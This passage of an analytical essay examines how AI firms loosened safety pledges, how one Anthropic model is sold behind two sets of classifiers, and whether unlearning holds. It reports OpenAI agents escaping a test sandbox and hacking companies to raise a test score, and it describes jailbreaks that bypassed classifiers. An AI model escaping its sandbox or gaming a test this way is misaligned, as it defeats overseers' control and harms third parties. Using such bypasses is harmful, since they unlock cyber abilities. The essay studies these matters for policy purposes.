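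It is less clear that the department replaced a limited AI with an unlimited one. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and said it had kept the same exceptions for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. If so, the department accepted from OpenAI much of what it had refused from Anthropic. Amodei reportedly told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer. Either way, OpenAI's exceptions will be most effective if the company is prepared to enforce them, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling has made enforcing them riskier.

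## AI companies' safety pledges under competition

A public safety pledge is a permission limit that an AI company sets on itself. The company can usually loosen it without anyone else's agreement, whereas the Pentagon needed Anthropic's agreement to change their contract. The pledge doesn't change what the company's models and engineers are able to do, so to lift it the company only has to edit a document and accept any loss of trust among staff, customers and regulators.

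Between January 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each loosened at least one well-known pledge while competing with one another. The evidence that competition caused the loosening is much stronger for some of these changes than for others.

### Four changes of wording

| Pledge and date of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policies, 10 January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No using the service to "develop or use weapons" |
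| Google's AI principles, 4 February 2025 | A list of applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and some surveillance | Human oversight, due diligence and respect for international law and human rights |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 15 April 2025 | No provision for what rivals do | OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
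| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 24 February 2026 | A pause in training if safeguards fall behind | Public goals, and recommendations that Anthropic will not commit to following alone |

OpenAI's usage policies tell customers what they may do with its models. The Intercept (2024) reported that OpenAI had removed the ban on military use. OpenAI had not announced the change, but in its changelog it described the rewrite as an attempt "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. Naval Technology reports that, according to a spokesperson, OpenAI was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and it was unclear whether the old policy allowed this. OpenAI had apparently started the work before it changed the rule.

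Google's pledge had lasted longer. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published it as a list in 2018, and the list covered surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms", according to Data Center Dynamics. When Google deleted the list, two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, defended the new principles in a blog post. Senator Markey's office released a letter complaining that the post never plainly disclosed the removal. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) relied on screenshots of the old page.

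The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for deciding which abilities are dangerous and what safeguards they need. OpenAI announced the clause about rivals publicly and attached four conditions. Before relaxing anything, it would confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment in public, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

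Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, linked each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards. PC Gamer quotes its requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards could not keep up. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says it will work towards the stricter measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

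None of these changes required an outsider's consent. Anthropic's rules required its board to approve changes to the policy, but directors face much of the same commercial pressure as managers. Anthropic gave the fullest notice of the three companies, with a long explanation and the complete new text.

Anthropic revised the policy three times in the two years and five months before version 3.0 and four times in the four and a half months after it, according to its list of versions (Anthropic, 2026), which includes marked-up copies showing each change. The latest revision took effect on 8 July. Some of the revisions may be minor, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop novel biological and chemical weapons.

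### Did competition cause the changes?

The dates alone prove little about why the companies changed their policies. OODA Loop points out that OpenAI rewrote its usage policies on the day it opened its GPT Store, a marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT. Google changed its principles a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic's new policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, but this is probably a coincidence, since the policy concerned training and safeguards rather than military use and must have taken much longer than a day to write.

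OpenAI did not cite competition in January 2024. It may well have wanted defence contracts, but a company with no rivals would want them too, so its motive looks more like ordinary commercial interest than a response to competition.

Google did cite competition. Hassabis and Manyika wrote of a "global competition" for AI leadership, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2025), and argued that democracies should lead. They mainly meant competition between countries, which might explain why Google wanted to work with armed forces. It explains less well why Google dropped its pledge against surveillance that violates international norms, since democracies would be expected to keep those norms anyway.

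The 2025 clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected competition to matter, because a rival's behaviour triggers it. But the clause concerns a possible future release, so it does not show that any rival had already forced OpenAI to weaken a safeguard.

The evidence is most direct for Anthropic, which said in a statement quoted by Firstpost that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. When it released the policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: the tests for dangerous abilities were ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements by itself.

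The first reason, which has little to do with rivals, is that the biological risk from Anthropic's models was hard to measure. The models had passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

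The third reason depends on competition less obviously. The research organisation RAND had described a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and judged it "currently not possible". A company without rivals could not have reached that level either, but it could have waited until it did. Anthropic loosened the pledge in anticipation of pausing while careless rivals carried on, a situation it feared but acknowledged had not yet arisen.

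Competition can also make pledges stricter. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own in 2023. This evidence too relies partly on timing, and Amodei is describing his own company's influence. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that stays near the front to set an example also spurs its rivals to build faster.

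### Pausing alone

Anthropic's main defence is that the public cares about the total risk from AI, not the risk from one company's models. The company argues that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research on the latest systems.

In a hypothetical race to build a very powerful system, the risk of a catastrophe depends on which company is first. A careful company has an 80% chance of being first, and the risk is 5% if it is. If a careless rival is first, the risk is 15%, so the overall risk is 7%. A pause for safety work cuts the careful company's own risk to 3% but reduces its chance of being first to 50%, which raises the overall risk to 9%. The pause would lower the overall risk if the rival's chance of being first stayed below one in three. It would also lower the overall risk, from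 5% to 4%, if the rival were as careful as the company was before the pause.

The argument is sometimes valid, depending on how close and how careless the rivals are. The company deciding whether to pause has a financial reason to see them as both close and careless.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused some of their work anyway. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its training. OpenAI disclosed another pause in September, which affected its most capable models.

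Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next generation of models from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, which is at least six weeks. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

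Anthropic delayed its training even though it had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier. Competition evidently leaves room for a delay of several weeks, but it might not leave room for a delay of a year. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, a judgment it will make itself.

Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses any model that advances the frontier to help develop later ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and rivals. If a new model speeds up research by 20% compared with the old one, which staff can still use during the wait, the company loses just under three days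 of progress in a 14-day wait and 18 days in a 90-day wait. Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment that may be extended.

### Pledges that allow for rivals

Critics of these revisions argue that a pledge a company can set aside because of competition will fail when people need it. A company that is far ahead loses little by delaying a release and might do so without any pledge. A promise to pause is most useful when a rival is close behind, because the company is then most tempted to carry on. Kydland and Prescott describe a similar problem, in which a government says it won't protect houses on a flood plain but has reason to protect them once people have built there.

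GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders regard the 2026 revision as a broken commitment, and that some now think AI companies' safety commitments are worthless.

Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document, and that some early rules turned out to be hard to apply. Before the change, the old policy also led Anthropic to develop better filters for chemical and biological weapons, which it put into service in May 2025. But Anthropic acknowledges that these safeguards were affordable. Ambiguous tests would justify redrawing the thresholds, but only the argument about rivals justifies making the strictest measures conditional on what others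 do.

OpenAI's clause resembles Halac and Yared's cap with an escape clause, except that OpenAI does the auditing. One of its conditions also becomes easier to meet as rivals release more dangerous models. If a rival's model already helps people make weapons, OpenAI can plausibly say that relaxing its own safeguards adds little to the overall risk, because anyone who wants the help can get it elsewhere. If several companies had such a clause, one release by the least careful developer could lead them all to relax their safeguards. The promise to remain more protective than the rival limits the damage, but how much it does so depends on how weak the rival's safeguards are.

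Anthropic's new policy also commits the company to following its stricter recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. This is a sensible response to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would prefer that everyone slowed down but does better by racing, whatever the others do. However, if two companies each promise to slow down only when the other does, they keep their promises whether both slow down or both keep racing. One of them still has to slow down first, or someone has to make them slow down together.

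Employees also put some pressure on AI companies. After the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI workers signed a letter urging their employers not to loosen limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. By then, Google's staff could no longer cite the 2018 list, so deleting a pledge may also make later objections easier to dismiss.

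### Giving the decision to someone outside

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues for preparing in advance, because companies and governments that wait until they need to slow down will be unable to coordinate or will have to use much cruder methods.

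Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November, goes further. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees. A waiting period would slow recursive self-improvement. An agency could hold back models that reached certain levels of ability without matching safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, observes that the government could then stop an internal training run as well as a release. He compares this to a licence to train.

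Under such a law, Anthropic could not lift the limit on its own by publishing a new version of its policy. To resume a blocked training run, it would have to satisfy the agency, persuade legislators to amend the law, or break the law and accept the penalty. The law would also bind its American rivals, so Anthropic would have less reason to fear that stopping would give them the lead.

Penalties for breaking a safety pledge matter as much as inspections. Anthropic has already given outside evaluators access, and Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. An evaluator without that power can discover that a company has broken its pledge but cannot force it to comply.

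On the day Amodei's outline appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that they proposed no government role and no enforcement. The limits would still be pledges even if every company adopted them.

The law already requires parts of these policies, and a company cannot remove those requirements by itself. California and the European Union require frontier developers to publish how they manage severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers those duties, while the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law. OpenAI can abandon these extra practices by itself.

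### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn this accusation. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford audits and risk assessments more easily than small ones, and a compulsory wait could help the leaders keep their lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf adds that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay the sale.

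Some of the details count against the charge. The rules would apply first to the most capable models, which include Anthropic's own. Amodei also wants states to be able to pass stricter laws, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from being sued. A company seeking light regulation would probably ask for the opposite on both points. But much depends on who sets the thresholds, and an agency without its own experts might have to rely on the companies for advice.

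Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, so his objection doesn't support leaving the pledges voluntary. A company that writes, interprets and amends its own pledge has more control over it than even a very successful lobbyist has over a law. The risk of capture is a good reason for legislators to get advice from people who don't work for AI companies, and to let an agency tighten a threshold without waiting for the industry to agree.

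### Who could repeal the law

A legal limit on developers would still be a permission limit, like the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, and Congress or the courts could loosen it. An agency could also grant exemptions or stop enforcing the law. A president who disliked the law could appoint an agency head who also disliked it.

Repeal would normally need the approval of the House, the Senate and the president. That is hard to get when rival parties share control of them, but much easier when one party controls all three, because their decisions are then far from independent.

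The same obstacles also make the law hard to pass. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that a bill could meet resistance from the White House. If Trump vetoed it, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

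American law also does little to restrain developers in China, so the argument against one company pausing alone applies to countries too. Amodei proposes seeking cooperation with China on safety while keeping export controls on the chips it needs. He thinks these controls can keep American companies far enough ahead to take precautions. If the lead is smaller than he thinks, Congress will be tempted to loosen the law, as Anthropic was tempted to loosen its pledge.

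State laws offer some protection if Congress repeals a federal limit, because a company that does business in California and New York would still have to obey those states' rules. That protection depends on Congress not preempting state laws, or overriding them with federal law. A 2025 proposal would have barred states from regulating AI without putting any federal rules in their place, and Amodei publicly opposed it. If a future Congress passed such a bill, it could lift the limits in every state with a single vote in each house and the president's signature.

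## One Anthropic model sold with two sets of safeguards

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to make Claude Opus 4.7 worse at attacking computer systems. That ought to be harder to undo than a pledge about future models, which a company can quickly rewrite. Two months later, Anthropic put a model far better at such attacks on general sale and relied on classifiers to keep the public from using that skill.

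### Reducing a skill in Opus 4.7

Anthropic already had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too good at hacking to release to everyone. Only selected organisations that defend important software could use it, through Project Glasswing. Opus 4.7 was released for general use a week later. Anthropic said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the new model's cyber capabilities during training, which means lowering them while leaving its other skills alone. The announcement did not explain the method.

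The test results show no clear reduction in Opus 4.7's hacking ability. According to Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the system card (the long safety report Anthropic publishes with each model), Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, both scored 96% on Cybench, a set of security puzzles. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use), Opus 4.7 scored 73% and Opus 4.6 scored 74%.

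A third test gives the model crashes from Firefox 147, an old version of the web browser, and asks it to turn them into an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to take control. Opus 4.7 produced a full exploit in 1.2% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 0.8%. If each model made 250 attempts, as in later runs of the test, that is three exploits for Opus 4.7 and two for Opus 4.6. Partial successes nearly doubled, from 22.8% for Opus 4.6 to 45.2% for Opus 4.7, which suggests that the newer model's hacking skills had not shrunk.

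The experiment may still have reduced Opus 4.7's hacking ability. Opus 4.7 was noticeably better at programming than Opus 4.6, and skill at programming tends to improve skill at hacking, so it might have scored higher without Anthropic's intervention. Testing this would require comparing it with a model trained the same way but without the reduction. The experiment probably doesn't explain the gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, which produced full exploits in 72% of attempts, because Opus 4.6 was just as far behind.

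Besides trying to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skill, Anthropic added safeguards that sorted cyber requests into three groups: prohibited uses, high-risk uses that might be legitimate, and lower-risk uses. By default the model helped only with the last group. Security professionals could apply to a new Cyber Verification Program for more help. Anthropic said it would use what it learned from these safeguards to work towards a broad release of models like Mythos. So it was already planning to limit the use of cyber skill through safeguards when it tried to reduce the skill itself in Opus 4.7.

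### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The broad release came on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, used the same underlying model but differed in their classifiers. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The same happens when they detect distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing one.

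This is an access limit, since the skill stays in the model, but it is milder than a refusal because someone whose harmless question sets off a classifier still gets an answer from a good model. That lets Anthropic make the classifiers stricter, and it deliberately set them to catch many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and Fable 5's was much larger than any earlier model's.

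The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic. They affected some users much more than others, because Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus, the older model. A biologist who paid for Fable would mostly have received Opus, while a programmer building a website might never notice the safeguards.

When nobody tried to get around the classifiers, Fable made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking. An outside partner sent it single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing safeguards). Fable complied with none of the requests. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, people competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour), but the UK's AI Security Institute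 made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks that preventing them all is probably impossible, and it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch the people using them.

Vetted users have an easier route because Anthropic can turn safeguards off for them. It planned to give selected biologists the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed and its cyber safeguards still on, while the Glasswing partners had their cyber safeguards lifted. If Anthropic had removed skills from the model instead, it would have had to train a separate version for each profession to offer this kind of access.

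Anthropic says applicants to the Cyber Verification Program must supply identity details, a description of their security work and a statement about their own security controls. The programme began with one level of access and now has three, only one of which is open to individuals. These checks concern who the applicant is when she applies, so a thief who later took over her account would presumably have the same access.

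### Withdrawn within hours, restored after 18 days

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. The order took effect immediately and required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. They were off worldwide within hours, according to noze's *Fable 5 redeployed*. If the furniture company's bookkeeper had been running on Fable, it would have stopped that night, even though the order was not aimed at American companies.

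The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and hadn't exposed any ability unique to Mythos. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it named the other models, so competitors could check its results.

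The model had not changed, and Anthropic could presumably have switched it back on in minutes, but Anthropic needed the government's agreement. The company spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with officials and Amazon, and trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, examined the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

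Part of the delay may have come from the lack of an agreed standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it needs, and how easily other people could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. Officials might have settled the matter in a few days if they had had such a standard, though they might also have disagreed about the score.

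The owner of the furniture company can lift her payment ban as quickly as she imposed it. Either Anthropic or the government could act alone to close access to Fable, but reopening it required both, so closing was quick and reopening was slow. This is useful in a safeguard because wrongly loosening a limit tends to do more harm than wrongly tightening it.

However, the suspension left the cyberdefenders in Project Glasswing without Mythos 5 for two weeks, while attackers carried on with other tools. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Partners outside the United States waited longer for access, and on 1 September the next version of Mythos was available only to American organisations.

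Had Anthropic published Fable's weights on 9 June, the order would have come three days too late.

### What Fable 5.1 allowed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. It presented the release as a response to customer complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two changes to what the public could do.

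Harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology triggered the biology classifiers 85% less often than at the launch of Fable 5. Requests about life sciences research still went to an Opus model. Scientists who needed more could eventually apply for Mythos 5.1 through a separate verification programme, which had enrolled its first participants.

Anthropic now let the public use Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the code programmers write. It still blocked writing exploits, penetration testing (staging an attack to test a system's defences) and looking for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually ship software. Anthropic reasons in its *System Card* (2026) for the new models that defenders normally have their own source code, while someone who has only the compiled program is more likely to be an attacker. With these changes and more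 precise classifiers, users of Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session.

The line between source code and compiled programs is sensible but less reliable for open-source software. Anyone can read Firefox's source code, including people who want to attack it.

Fable 5.2, released in November, kept the arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists robust cyber and biology safeguards, and says that Opus 4.8 answers most flagged cyber requests and the newer Opus 5 answers those about biology. Security teams and life scientists could still apply for fewer restrictions. The price fell by a fifth, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

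### More accurate safeguards, or looser ones?

Anthropic describes the changes in Fable 5.1 as a gain in accuracy. A less charitable reading is that the company relaxed its safeguards because customers were annoyed. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). Customers who can leave have some of the power that the Pentagon had over its contract terms, although they use it less publicly.

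The change to the biology safeguard seems mostly to make it more accurate. The safeguard was never meant to block questions about a child's fever, and blocking fewer of them does little to help anyone planning an attack.

The cyber figure is harder to interpret because it combines the effects of a rule change and better classifiers. Anthropic says in one place that its safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives" and attributes this partly to the new permission to look for vulnerabilities. But when Fable 5 blocked such a request in June, it was usually following its rules, and the request became a false positive only once the rules changed. Suppose the old safeguards blocked 100 requests over some period and the new ones block 40. If 45 of the original 100 were searches for flaws in source code, the new rule accounts for three quarters of the drop. If only ten were, it accounts for one sixth.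 Better classifiers account for the rest in each case. Anthropic gives only the combined figure. Some of the drop may also come from undoing the extra false alarms introduced by the classifier trained in June.

Anthropic's main evidence that protection remained effective is a test in which Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially all of a set of harmful cyber requests. This is reassuring about exploits but less informative about the new permission, because searching source code for flaws presumably no longer counts as harmful and so would not appear in the test.

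There are better reasons to think the new permission adds little risk. On an Anthropic test that asks a model to find and exploit flaws in open-source software, Mythos 5.1 found something in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%. Opus 5 was already on general sale, and its users could search source code for flaws. The two models differed much more in exploiting flaws. Mythos 5.1 reached the highest grade of exploit on 17 targets, and Opus 5 did so on four. The research group Epoch AI found a similar split when it reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, with a real jump in exploiting flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If the danger lies mostly in exploits, a rule that allows searching for flaws but blocks exploiting them draws the line in roughly the right place.

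The change still loosens the safeguards. In June, a report that Fable could be made to identify vulnerabilities helped to trigger an export order. Less than three months later, identifying vulnerabilities in source code was an advertised feature. The government may have overreacted in June, or it may have worried mainly about the one demonstration of an exploit, which Fable 5.1 is still meant to block. But a customer who complained in July could do something in September that the June rules had prevented.

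The timing doesn't show that the complaints caused the change. On launch day Anthropic had already said that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and that it would narrow them as soon as it could. It also kept a wider safety margin on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 5 because the new model was better at hacking, even though a narrower margin would have made the model more convenient and easier to sell. But in the same release it strengthened its defences against distillation. Anthropic calls distillation a safety risk because a copied model may have no safeguards, but a company would also want to stop competitors from copying its product for commercial reasons.

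It seems most plausible that Anthropic wanted fewer interventions for commercial reasons and looked for the ones it could remove at the least risk. Customer complaints are also one of the main ways a company learns that a classifier is blocking the wrong people. A change that let through more exploits in order to keep customers would count against Anthropic, but its tests show no sign of one. Anthropic ran most of these tests itself, though it also commissioned outside testing of how well the safeguards resist attack.

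### Why guard a skill instead of removing it?

Anthropic's evidence suggests that hacking skill is hard to separate from general ability. Anthropic did not specifically train Opus 5 for cyber tasks and attributes the model's hacking skill to general improvement. Opus 5 still produced full exploits in 131 of 250 attempts on the Firefox test, compared with about three for Opus 4.7. Similarly, in biology, Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this task.

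Removing such a skill might also remove much of a model's programming ability, and programming is a large part of what Anthropic sells. Stripe, a payments company, reported that Fable 5 converted a 50-million-line program in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. A model can't do that kind of work well without understanding how software fails.

Defenders also want the hacking skill. Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give them time to repair important software before equally capable models became generally available or reached criminals, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. A Fable without that skill would have been safer to sell to the public, but defenders would then have needed a different model, and Anthropic would have had to pay for both.

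Classifiers are also much quicker to adjust than the main model is to retrain. Between June and September, Anthropic tightened its cyber safeguards once and loosened them once, and retraining the main model on that schedule would be very difficult. In June, it acknowledged accepting overly broad safeguards to release Fable as soon as possible.

All of this is indirect evidence about motive. Anthropic had safety, technical and commercial reasons to prefer guarding, so we can infer little from its choice about which mattered most. It has not given up on reduction entirely. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, says that Anthropic deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, and thinks this is partly why the model cannot chain exploits together as Mythos 5 can. That may well have helped, but Opus 5 still succeeded in more than half of its attempts on the Firefox test.

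When a model is limited by safeguards rather than by ability, more depends on the safeguards. Someone who got past every safeguard on Opus 4.7 would have had a model that almost never produced a full Firefox exploit, whereas the model behind Fable 5's classifiers did so in 88.4% of attempts. The model can't be counted on to stop an attacker by itself. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to believe people who claimed, without proof, to be authorised.

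### Each new model is a new decision

Anthropic's results on the Firefox test show how little the limit on one model did to restrain the next.

| Model | Full exploits | Who could use its hacking skills |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | The public, with no classifier blocking cyber requests |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.2% | The public, with riskier requests blocked |
| Mythos Preview | 72% | Selected organisations |
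| Mythos 5 | 88.4% | Selected organisations; Opus 4.8 answered the public's cyber requests |
| Opus 5 | 52.4% | The public, with riskier requests blocked |
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.0% | Vetted users; Opus 4.8 answered most of the public's risky cyber requests |

Whatever Anthropic did to Opus 4.7 changed only that model's weights. A successor gets new training data, new exercises and usually more computing power, and it will acquire the skill again unless somebody decides to hold it back again. The people making that decision may face new competitors and trust their classifiers more. Data filtering has the same weakness, because it has to be repeated for each new model, and a company can skip it without having to repair anything.

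The experiments on removing skills measure how much retraining it takes to put a skill back into the same model. Anthropic did not have to do this retraining because it was going to train a new model anyway. Its easiest way to lift a capability limit was to wait for that model. An outsider who only wanted the skill could also wait, but would then have to deal with the new model's safeguards.

A company's weaker models also catch up with the ones it restricts. On CyScenarioBench, another hacking test, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without its safeguards, and Mythos 5.1 had scored 61.7%. So by November, the model Anthropic recommended for everyday work scored higher without safeguards than the one it had reserved for vetted users in September. A company that limits access by restricting only its most capable model has to extend the limit to its ordinary models within a few months.

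Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 all pass risky cyber requests to Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic has had better models to offer since the summer and could have moved the fallback to Opus 5, as it did for biology. Because the classifiers hand over these requests, Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on the cyber tests. The older model's lack of skill still protects the public, but only because Anthropic keeps it running and keeps sending the requests to it. A change of settings could send them to a more capable model.

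## What it costs to restore a skill removed from a model

Anthropic tried to reduce the hacking skill of Opus 4.7, and it could regain that skill by training its next model. Someone who has only one model, such as a downloaded open-weight model, would have to restore a removed skill in that model. The case for removing an ability depends on restoration being slow and expensive, as it is for the furniture company if a specialist needs three weeks to restore the bookkeeper's payment skill.

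Researchers have tested this assumption, mostly on small models and with harmless skills in place of dangerous ones. The assumption often fails when the developer removes a skill from a finished model. It is more reliable when the model never learned the skill, although restoring it can still cost much less than training a new model.

### How unlearning works

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, which the next layer takes as input. One of the best-known unlearning methods, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles these numbers whenever the text concerns a chosen subject.

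The developer needs two collections of text, as *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains. The forget data covers the unwanted subject, and the retain data covers things the model should still be able to do. She keeps an unchanged copy of the model for comparison and picks a random list of numbers, u, as a target. Then she trains the model further. At a chosen layer, forget data should come to produce numbers close to the target, while retain data should produce nearly the same numbers as in the unchanged copy. If h stands for the numbers in the edited model and h₀ for those in the unchanged copy, the training tries to minimise

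(average of |h − cu|² on forget data) + α × (average of |h − h₀|² on retain data)

The developer chooses c, which sets the size of the target numbers, and α, which sets how much weight the training gives to protecting other skills.

To remove the payment skill from the AI bookkeeper, a developer might use banking guides as forget data and invoices as retain data. Given a request to pay a supplier, the chosen layer of the edited model would produce something close to noise, which the later layers could not turn into a correct transfer. But the edit might also make the bookkeeper worse at reconciling accounts, which draws on much of the same knowledge.

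Knowledge targeted by unlearning may still be in the model's weights, obscured in a way that a little further training can undo. The *International AI Safety Report*'s November 2025 update cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports tests of several well-known unlearning methods, none of which prevented a model from relearning the material.

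### Eight examples of Perl

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, looked for an edit that a developer could use to remove a dangerous skill discovered in a finished model. The edit had to survive attempts to undo it and leave other skills intact. They tested public models with 67 million to 8 billion weights, using geography, facts about film directors, and the programming language Perl as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. None of the methods they tried met all the requirements.

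Perl makes a good test because a computer can check whether the model's programs work by running them. An edit counted as clean only if it cut the model's success rate in Python and Bash, two other programming languages, by less than 10 percentage points each.

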